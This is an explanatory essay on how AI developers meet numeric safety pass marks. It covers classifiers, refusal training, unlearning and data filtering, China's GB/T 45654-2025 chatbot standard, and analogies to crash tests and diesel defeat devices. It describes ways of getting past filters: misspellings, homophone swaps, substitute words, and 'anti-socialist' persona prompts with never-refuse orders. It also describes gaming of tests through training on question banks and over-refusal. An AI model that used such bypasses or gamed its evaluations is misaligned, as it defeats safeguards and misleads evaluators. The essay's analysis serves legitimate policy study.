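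AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that even the three companies with detailed reports do too little to elicit their models' capabilities, and that they share too little for outsiders to judge how much capability they miss. A developer may still test carefully and publish nothing about it. Weak elicitation needn't be deliberate, since a rushed team would get the same low score as a cynical one. The pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities would make a low score easier to accept in either case.

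### Filters around the model

A filter makes the finished service safer without changing the model. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that read prompts and replies and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples written to fit a "constitution", here a set of rules about what to block.

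The first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. On a popular service, even this small increase would inconvenience many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

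A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper system. As the model writes, a *probe* (a very simple classifier) reads the model's internal activity. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already done the computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. Anthropic developed it in stages and had red-teamers attack each version:

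| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate filters for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

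A serious breach here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The 3.5 is easy to misread. It means that the new filter needs 3.5% of the older filter's computing, not 3.5% of the model's. If the older filter still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds less than 1%. (This is a rough figure, since the older system in the comparison isn't identical to the one that Sharma and colleagues measured.)

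The cheapest system also had the lowest rate of serious breaches, but that rate is based on a single breach, which is too few to rank the system confidently. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be more than five times the measured one, which would make it higher than the older system's. Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for one attack that worked on all eight questions and found none, which is probably better evidence for the system.

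The filter covers only the subjects in its constitution, so a developer that also wants to block fraud, for example, has to write new rules and train on them. Experts can still get through some versions. Specialists working outside the reward programme fully broke the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The protection disappears if a developer releases the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

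Filters are a good way to pass a red-team test of the finished service. They don't improve a model's score on a test of its raw output, and they don't help it stay under a ceiling if the tester switches safeguards off first.

### Training the model to behave differently

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of good replies, or pairs of replies with the better one marked, and adjust its weights to make the good replies more likely. Once training ends, the method adds nothing to the cost of running the model. The protection also stays with the weights, at least until somebody retrains them.

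This training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training in versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 acted mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. If training has mostly taught it to open with an apology, an attacker who gets it past the opening may meet little further resistance. A test that only asks dangerous questions and counts refusals would miss this weakness.

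Researchers have since found ways to make safety training affect more than the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains the model in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers, the method's total suppression of unsafe wording was about three times that of standard training on pairs of replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, it was 2.7 times as strong. The method also made three models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening of a reply.

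*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes another method, which inserts the kind of marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into an unfinished answer and reads the model's internal activity at that point. This activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than the activity at the last word written, and the separation becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. So a model can carry a usable warning signal deep into a harmful answer even while it continues writing. Shallow refusals are therefore a weakness of common training methods that developers can address.

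The content of the training examples also matters. Test-specific training uses situations that closely resemble the test, while training on principles and reasons teaches the model why some conduct is better and can need less data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got about the same test result from 3 million tokens of ethical advice as from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and training on the advice carried over better to other tests.

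Both amounts are tiny. Even the small research models in the next comparison trained on 550 billion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as the larger of Anthropic's two sets. Most of the work is in writing good examples and checking their effects. Test-specific training has an advantage here that token counts don't measure, because the developer can use the test to decide what to write. A developer that trains on principles has to work out what to teach, then find another test to check whether it worked.

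### Suppressing dangerous knowledge after training

A model trained to refuse a request still contains the knowledge needed to answer it, so some developers try to remove that knowledge. Doing this to a finished model is often called *unlearning*. One method, *circuit breaking*, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity while harmless text leaves that activity unchanged. This takes a fairly short extra round of training, which a developer can do shortly before launch.

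Suppression works well on ordinary tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared it with filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The comparison used models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Suppression did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer separately. Neither did much damage to general knowledge. Under a ceiling based on these tests, a developer would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

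They gave different results when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods applied after training could resist. Suppression wore off quickly, even when the retraining used harmless encyclopedia articles. Companies routinely retrain downloaded models on their own documents, so they could remove the suppression by accident.

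Other experiments also found an advantage for filtering over suppressing knowledge, but the size of the gap varied. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much retraining a model needed to catch up with one trained on all the data. Models that had never seen the medical words needed 13 times as many tokens as models with suppressed knowledge. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, as O'Brien and colleagues did, the ratio was 1.5. The two studies used different models, subjects, suppression methods and measures of recovery, so the advantage of filtering looks real but its size depends a lot on how a developer does it.

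### Removing dangerous material before training

Data filtering changes what the model learns. O'Brien and colleagues first searched the training documents for suspicious terms, which took little computing and cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then checked the rest. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $9,000.

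For a larger developer the bill would be much bigger, but so would the cost of training. The choice of classifier matters too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a large language model was the best at recognising dangerous documents in a trial on artificial examples, but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. Using it to double-check a small classifier's choices gave worse results than using the small classifier alone. Filtering with the small classifier cut the trained model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other subjects. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

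The bigger drawback is timing. A developer has to choose what data to remove before it trains the model, possibly long before it knows what a regulator will test. If it discovers a gap afterwards, it must either retrain the model from scratch or fall back on filters and suppression. A company that learns of a new pass mark after finishing a model will almost certainly do the latter.

Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little general biology knowledge along with the medical knowledge. The models trained without medical documents also became harder to control in one respect, because when the researchers taught them to refuse medical questions, they refused ordinary requests almost as often. Removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents avoided this problem, and those models refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered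 model did.

Removing words and phrases was also much more thorough than removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, performed only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model would after about one seven-thousandth of the training. With whole documents removed, it performed as well as an unfiltered model would after about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though the most capable commercial models are far larger than any of these.

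A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up without any precise facts. It therefore suits a rule that limits dangerous knowledge better than one that sets a minimum standard for replies.

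Even 10,000 steps of retraining isn't much. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at the same assumed price. They think an attacker would find good data harder to get, since the test questions and documents they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien has warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution for downloadable models when it isn't enough on its own.

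Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies filter hazardous material out of their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have the resources to do so but are "incredibly secretive" about training, partly because of competition and copyright. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for a model it released for download.

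A developer may also want to keep the knowledge for some customers, such as a laboratory working on vaccines. With ordinary filtering, it would have to train a second model, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls prohibitively expensive for the largest systems. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid this. They gave a model a separate compartment for each of four sensitive subjects and steered what it learned about each into the matching compartment. Deleting a compartment removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, even against later retraining, and one training run replaced five. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

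### The costs side by side

A developer pays some of these costs once and others with every reply. Suppose it spends $500 million on training a model and $2 billion on running it (both invented figures). Data filtering, at 1% of the training budget, would cost $5 million. The first Constitutional Classifiers, at 23.7% of running costs, would have cost $474 million, enough for managers to fight over. Their successor, a year later, would cost about $17 million, which managers might hardly notice.

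| Method | What changes | Published cost | Known robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the version, format or grader | Only the test | A few extra test runs | None, because the model is no safer |
| Weak elicitation (under a ceiling) | Only the test | Saves money | None; hidden capabilities can appear with a larger budget |
| Classifiers around the model | The service | First version: 23.7% more computing and 0.38 points more refusals. Successor: probably under 1% more computing, with 0.05% of traffic refused | One serious breach in 198,000 attempts; covers chosen subjects only and is lost if the weights are released |
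| Test-specific training | The model's behaviour | About 85 million tokens of examples | Good on similar tests, weaker elsewhere |
| Training on principles and reasons | The model's behaviour | About 3 million tokens for a similar score | Carried over better in Anthropic's tests |
| Suppression after training | Access to knowledge | A short extra round of training | Fades even under harmless retraining |
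| Filtering data before training | What the model learns | Under 1% of training computing, plus some neighbouring knowledge | Withstood 10,000 steps of retraining; fails when a user supplies the information |
| Removable compartments | Where the model stores knowledge | One training run in place of five | Similar to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters; not used in Anthropic's products |

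## China's pass-rate standard for chatbots

GB/T 45654-2025 is the clearest case of a government setting a numeric safety bar for AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but developers can't easily ignore it because it supports the registration that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, requires before a public launch. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had registered 663 language models by 1 December 2025.

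The CAC's first proposal was much stricter than a 90% pass mark. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that the April 2023 draft rules required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Academics objected in print, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the rules before publishing them that July. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI also helped draft the pass-rate standard itself, alongside universities and state institutes.

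### The test step by step

The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover 31 types of risk and every language and medium the service offers. The tester must update the bank at least once a month. For the test, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people grade the replies. In a parallel check, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions and grades the replies with software, such as a keyword filter or a classifier. In both checks, at least 90% of the replies must be free of all 31 risks.

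Refusals have their own tests, with a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must answer. The standard also sets pass marks for the training data:

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, graded by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's replies, graded by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
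| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |

Only the 90% pass mark appears in the main requirements. The other pass marks and all the sample sizes come from an appendix labelled "for reference".

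The company offering the service can write the test questions, train the model and grade the replies itself. Under the standard, companies are to repeat their in-house assessment after every important update, and regulators and outside assessors can use the same procedure as a guide. Officials also run their own tests, apparently with questions that companies don't see beforehand.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer has to meet it by changing the model's training data or by training the model further.

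One way to pass is to train on test questions, and the standard openly suggests it. One of its two examples of safety measures is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model, and then test again. The other is to train on safety data labelled by human annotators. The standard doesn't require a held-out test, so a developer may train a model on a question bank and then test it with questions from the same bank. The monthly updates help a little, but the new questions may closely resemble the old ones, especially if the same team writes both.

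However, the standard also requires some specific methods. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a developer must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection and filter everything before training. It must also screen what users type, employ staff to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. So when a Chinese developer filters its data or screens its users' questions, it may be doing so only because the standard requires it. CSET says in the introduction to its English translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

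### What counts as an acceptable reply

Eight of the 31 risks fall under socialist core values: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; harming national security, interests or image; promoting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; and anything else that Chinese law prohibits. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

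Many of the listed types of content would count as unsafe in most countries, while others reflect the Chinese government's political priorities. The list has no separate entry for weapons or hacking, although the entries on terrorism and people's health could cover some requests for help with them. A high score is therefore mostly evidence of control over content, and only weak evidence about the catastrophic risks that the EU and California regulate.

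A refusal contains none of the listed risks, so outside those sensitive services it should normally count as acceptable. A model that refused every question would then score 100% on the main test. The 5% limit on over-refusal is there to prevent this. It applies to a bank of questions that the model must answer, which has to include at least 20 questions on each of several topics, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't comply just by teaching its model to avoid politics.

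### Luck, retests and the choice of questions

A model tested on 1,000 questions needs 900 acceptable replies to pass. If its true rate of acceptable replies is 89%, it will still pass about 17% of the time. A developer that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a model with a true rate of about 91.4%.

The standard doesn't limit the number of attempts, and retesting raises the chance of passing. If the developer of the 89% model can make five attempts, each with freshly drawn questions, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 60%, compared with 17% for a single attempt.

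Requiring both checks makes a lucky pass less likely. If the questions for human graders and for software are drawn independently, and both grade accurately, the 89% model passes both only about 3% of the time, or 13% with five attempts. A small question bank also limits luck. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 uses half the questions, so the model's score can't differ much from its rate on the whole bank. If the model always answers a given question the same way, its chance of passing a single check falls from 17% to about 9%, and its chance of passing at least once in five attempts falls from 60% to about 37%.

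A developer gains more by choosing which questions go in the bank than by relying on luck in which ones are drawn. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. That comes to 1,130, which leaves 870 of the 2,000 for the developer to allocate. If a model replies acceptably to 60% of the questions on core values and 98% of the rest, its true rate across the bank is 90.4% when core values get the minimum 400 questions and 79% when they get half the bank.

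There is no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can also fail one completely and still pass overall. Fifty bad replies on ethnic hatred, for example, would lower its score by only 2.5 percentage points across a bank of 2,000 questions. The questions could also be easy, because the standard says they should be capable of producing risky output from the model but doesn't set a level of difficulty.

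### How companies prepare

Companies can buy help with the test. Woo (2025) described the new rules in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025. The article's summary line on a news site, also under Woo's name, said the test had "spawned specialized agencies" that help AI companies pass. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* likens them to test-prep services that help companies train their chatbots. An agency could drill a model on likely questions or improve its behaviour more broadly. Drilling is probably quicker, and a client who is paying for a pass has little reason to ask for broader improvements.

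This trade existed before the standard. In July 2024, McMorrow and Hu (2024), in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, quoted staff at groups that were already helping companies through the CAC's review. The regulator then used guidance issued that February, which also limited refusals to 5%. CAC officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and reviewed its training data.

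An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told McMorrow and Hu that a CAC team had come to the company's office to audit it. The company failed, wasn't clear why, and asked its peers for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on the second attempt, after a process lasting months. Official retests are therefore much slower than the five quick attempts in the arithmetic above, and a developer that doesn't know which answers failed will find it harder to train on them. But the company still responded by trying to work out what the examiners wanted and changing the model until it passed.

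A developer in Shanghai said that models have to respond during the CAC's tests, but "once they go live, no one is watching". After the tests, some companies blocked every question about Xi, because a bad answer could get them into trouble and an unnecessary refusal probably wouldn't. Blocking a whole subject is one of the easiest safeguards to apply, but the limit on refusals ruled it out during the test.

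These few anonymous accounts date from 2024, so they can't show how common either practice was or whether it continued after the standard took effect. But they come from people who had been through the process, so they provide firsthand evidence that the published rules don't.

### Filters outside the model

The best technical evidence on live services comes from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five popular chatbots 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated everything five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each service, which let them see text that the service sent but didn't display.

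All five services used filters outside the model. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Some filters acted on the question, some after a web search, and some while the model was answering. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen wrote an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced it with a content warning.

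Most services blocked the same questions every time, but their filters on answers were much less consistent. When a service blocked an answer at least once, it did so in all five runs in only 29 of 349 cases. Ablove and colleagues also got past the filters for every blocked question by misspelling words, swapping Chinese characters for ones that sound alike, or asking the model to use substitute words in its reply. The models then gave relevant answers, so in these cases the filters had been stopping answers that the models' training did not prevent.

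The services' underlying models might still have passed a test of raw output. The researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship, whereas the standard's question bank also covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. A filter can also block a reply that the standard would accept, as probably happened with the name of China's president.

Later tests also found filters in the service used to reach a model rather than in the model itself. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about companies' annual reports. On the interface run by its maker, Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk". When Spörer sent the same requests through another company's service, the model answered all 20. Eight of the questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Six were about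 the video game company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

Such refusals were rare in this financial test. Apart from Kimi's 20 refusals, the eight models from Chinese companies refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts. But the same pattern appears when people use the models without the companies' services. Woo reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, though some remained in the models.

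Developers rely heavily on filters even though filters don't count toward the 90% test, partly because 90% isn't nearly enough for a live service. If a chatbot receives 100,000 questions a day that are as risky as the test's, a model that just passes will give 10,000 unacceptable replies. Regulators can shut a service down, and a filter is an inexpensive way to catch many of those replies. China's internet companies have also used keyword filters for years, so they already have the lists, software and staff.

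The filters are therefore good evidence of how companies respond to the risk of punishment after launch, but weak evidence of how they choose a method for passing the test. Companies were already using filters before the standard took effect, and the standard separately requires them to screen users' questions. To isolate the effect of the pass mark, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without a pass mark, or follow the same companies' training choices before and after November 2025.

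### Similar scores by different routes

A benchmark from September 2026 comes closer to the official test. Cui and colleagues gave 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 from a public set released by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard, and wrote the other 203 about China's constitution.

Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 at 98.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 95.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 98.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short at 84.2%, as did two Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B at 86.4% and the older Yi-34B at 73.2%.

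Major American models are mostly unavailable in China, so Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to prepare for this test. Their ordinary safety training was apparently enough to pass, at least on these questions, which makes sense because much of the risk list concerns discrimination, crime and other people's rights. Chinese models scored higher on average in every category, with the widest gaps on core values and the constitution. A developer can evidently pass without training for the test, although any of these companies could have included the public questions in its training data, deliberately or by accident.

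McMorrow and Hu report much lower scores from a 2024 test in which a Fudan laboratory asked chatbots harder questions about core socialist values. ByteDance's model scored highest, at 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1%. The models were older, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap that large suggests that the choice of questions matters at least as much as whether the pass mark is 85%, 90% or 95%.

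Grading is another source of doubt. When Cui and colleagues compared a single AI judge with the majority verdict of three legal experts on 249 replies, the judge caught only 59% of the violations. Three AI judges that had learned from experts' corrections caught 95.5%. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

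Models with similar scores can also differ in how well they apply the underlying principles. Cui and colleagues gave ten models the text of the constitution and tested whether they could apply it to particular situations, giving no credit for a bare refusal. DeepSeek-7B scored 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98%, although DeepSeek-7B had done slightly better on the main test. DeepSeek-7B is a much smaller model, so ability probably explains much of the difference. Across the ten models, the two scores correlated fairly closely (0.69).

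The researchers also tried to provoke the models. They first told each one to adopt an "anti-socialist" character with no respect for rules, and then added an order never to refuse:

| Average acceptable replies | Original question | With hostile character | With order not to refuse as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 97.0% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Foreign models | 88.6% | 75.4% | 61.4% |

Chinese models held up much better, and even their lowest average would barely pass. But the hostile instructions mentioned core socialist values and China's AI regulations by name, so a model could have refused because it recognised those phrases. The Chinese models' refusal rate did rise from 80% to 98% when the character was added. An attack that avoided those phrases would be a better test of robustness.

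However, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that recent testing had found Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak in English than American ones, though by some measures their ordinary replies were safer. This is roughly consistent with companies having concentrated on the language and subjects that Chinese officials care about most, but the companies could also just have had less English safety data to train on.

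Even a good score on raw output doesn't show how the developer achieved it. A little extra training can change political answers a lot. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and the retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Models can also pick up such material from the web without anyone intending it. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at UC San Diego who co-wrote a study of how governments influence chatbots, stresses that its results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments. A developer that trains on heavily filtered Chinese text might therefore get many acceptable answers without practising on a question bank, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from a competitor that had practised for months.

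## What carmakers, engine makers and schools did when a test set the bar

A car's safety features are easier to inspect than a chatbot's, because an engineer can take off the bumper. Carmakers, engine makers and schools have prepared for official tests for decades, and researchers have compared their results on those tests with what happened outside them.

### One side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The ratings have no legal force, but a good one helps sell cars. In 2012 IIHS added the small overlap test, in which 25% of a car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This imitates a front corner striking a tree or another car, an impact that bypasses most of the structure that protects people in a head-on crash. IIHS tested only the driver's side,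 because cars on the road always have a driver but often have no passenger.

At first, about 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and measured intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin.

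| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar performance on both sides |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion than on the driver's side |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked symmetrical, but had substantially more intrusion |
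| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked symmetrical, but had substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different sides; 10 inches more intrusion, and the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different sides; 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Four of the seven vehicles had a clearly weaker structure on the passenger's side. Only the Tucson kept its good rating, so counting the lost ratings overstates how many manufacturers had strengthened just one side. The small differences between the two sides of the Tucson and CR-V could be ordinary variation between tests, or could come from the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals, which also brace the driver's side.

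IIHS thinks the manufacturers of the Forester and CX-5 probably used a stronger material, or a few extra millimetres of it, on the driver's side only. The difference wasn't visible, so it took another crash test to find it.

Toyota said it "took immediate steps" on the driver's side rather than wait to re-engineer both sides, according to a statement quoted in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (Meier, 2016). It was already protecting both sides in cars built on its new platform, starting with the 2016 Prius. David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, said the institute had urged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

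This was a reasonable trade for a year or two, since a driver is present in every crash. The previous Tucson had rated poor, but after a full redesign the new one did well on both sides. Protecting both sides is presumably cheapest during a redesign, much as an AI developer can filter training data only before it trains a model.

The best evidence that the small overlap test shaped the cars comes from the older moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width. IIHS engineers also ran that test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well, including the RAV4, which had just done worst of the seven. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that manufacturers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. So Toyota had built the RAV4 to protect both front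 seats in the moderate overlap crash, which was tested on both sides.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and from 2018 it required at least an acceptable result for its top award. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* (Schmitz, 2017) reports that ten of the first 13 midsize cars rated good. Comparing them with the seven SUVs isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because they were different kinds of car and their makers had known since 2016 that the test might be coming. But by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

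The driver-side test also seems to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one, so acceptable-rated vehicles already had most of the benefit.

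These figures cover all frontal crashes because crash records don't identify small overlap crashes. The effect in small overlap crashes, which the test imitates, is probably larger. But manufacturers that improved their ratings may have made other safety improvements at the same time, which would make the test look more effective than it was.

Toyota probably didn't leave RAV4 passengers worse off by strengthening the driver's side, but early American air bag rules did make some people worse off. Regulators tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed created extra risk for children and smaller adults, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review. Regulators later wrote a more sophisticated test.

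### Truck engines that saved fuel on the motorway

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved heavy truck engines using a laboratory test that simulated city driving. Electronic controllers had made it easy to run an engine differently on motorways, where trucks also spend long hours. During the test, the controller delayed fuel injection, which kept nitrogen oxides down. After a spell of steady driving, which the test didn't include, it injected fuel earlier, which saved fuel but increased pollution.

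Coglianese and Nash (2017), in *The Law of the Test*, treat the truck case as a forerunner of the Volkswagen scandal. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, according to their summary, *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. By one estimate, that was like adding 65 million cars a year to American roads, and it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

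The EPA sued seven manufacturers, which together made over 95% of the country's heavy-duty diesel engines. They settled in October 1998. The EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement* puts the penalty at $83.4 million and the manufacturers' total spending under the settlement at more than $1 billion.

Customers had good reason to like these engines. The EPA estimated that the controllers improved fuel economy by 4–8%. For a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at six miles per gallon (assumed figures), a 6% saving is about 1,000 gallons a year. A manufacturer that kept its engines clean on the motorway would have had to sell engines that used more fuel than its competitors' did, and it would have gained nothing under the test. That probably helps to explain why nearly the whole industry used these controllers.

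The manufacturers denied breaking the law, and *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) sets out their side in detail. Caterpillar, one of the companies sued, partly funded the work, but much of the evidence comes from government documents. The engines passed the official test, and the manufacturers argued that the numerical limits applied only under the test's conditions. Caterpillar had told the EPA in 1978 that manufacturers had no choice but to design engines for whatever test the agency prescribed.

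Morriss and colleagues also argue that EPA staff knew about the controllers for years. A congressional staff report dated the first warnings to 1991, when Mercedes-Benz showed officials that a competitor's engine changed its timing after running longer than the test lasted. An EPA employee who reviewed the data wrote that manufacturers were using electronic controls to tailor performance to the test. EPA officials said they discovered the problem only in 1997. If the congressional report is right, the EPA knew about the flaw in its test for about seven years without fixing it, while manufacturers kept selling engines that exploited it.

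The settlement closed the loophole mainly by adding tests. One was a European test that ran engines steadily at 13 points, which is much closer to motorway driving. Engines also had to stay within about 1.25 times the standard across a wide range of conditions. The settlement required checks on engines in use as well, which the EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) later made a general requirement. Together these rules made it much harder to design an engine for only one set of conditions, but they also made engine design harder in general. An engineer at General Motors complained that a truck climbing a steep hill with a full load on a hot day now had to meet the same limits as an empty one going downhill.

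### Lawful tuning and illegal defeat devices

Every engine maker designs for the test to some extent. A *defeat device* is a part or program that weakens pollution controls outside the test. An internal EPA memo from 1972, quoted by Morriss and colleagues, noted that even a carburettor could strictly count as one, because it changes how an engine runs according to conditions. The memo objected only to devices that a manufacturer intended to "beat the test".

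Volkswagen clearly crossed that line. As the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn describes it, the company's software checked signs such as whether the steering wheel was moving and whether two wheels or four were turning. If the car seemed to be on a laboratory's rollers, the software ran the pollution controls properly. Otherwise it switched to settings that improved performance and weakened the controls. On the road, emissions could be more than 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to programming nearly 11 million cars to cheat, according to *The VW scandal and evolving emissions regulations* (Klier and Linn, 2016).

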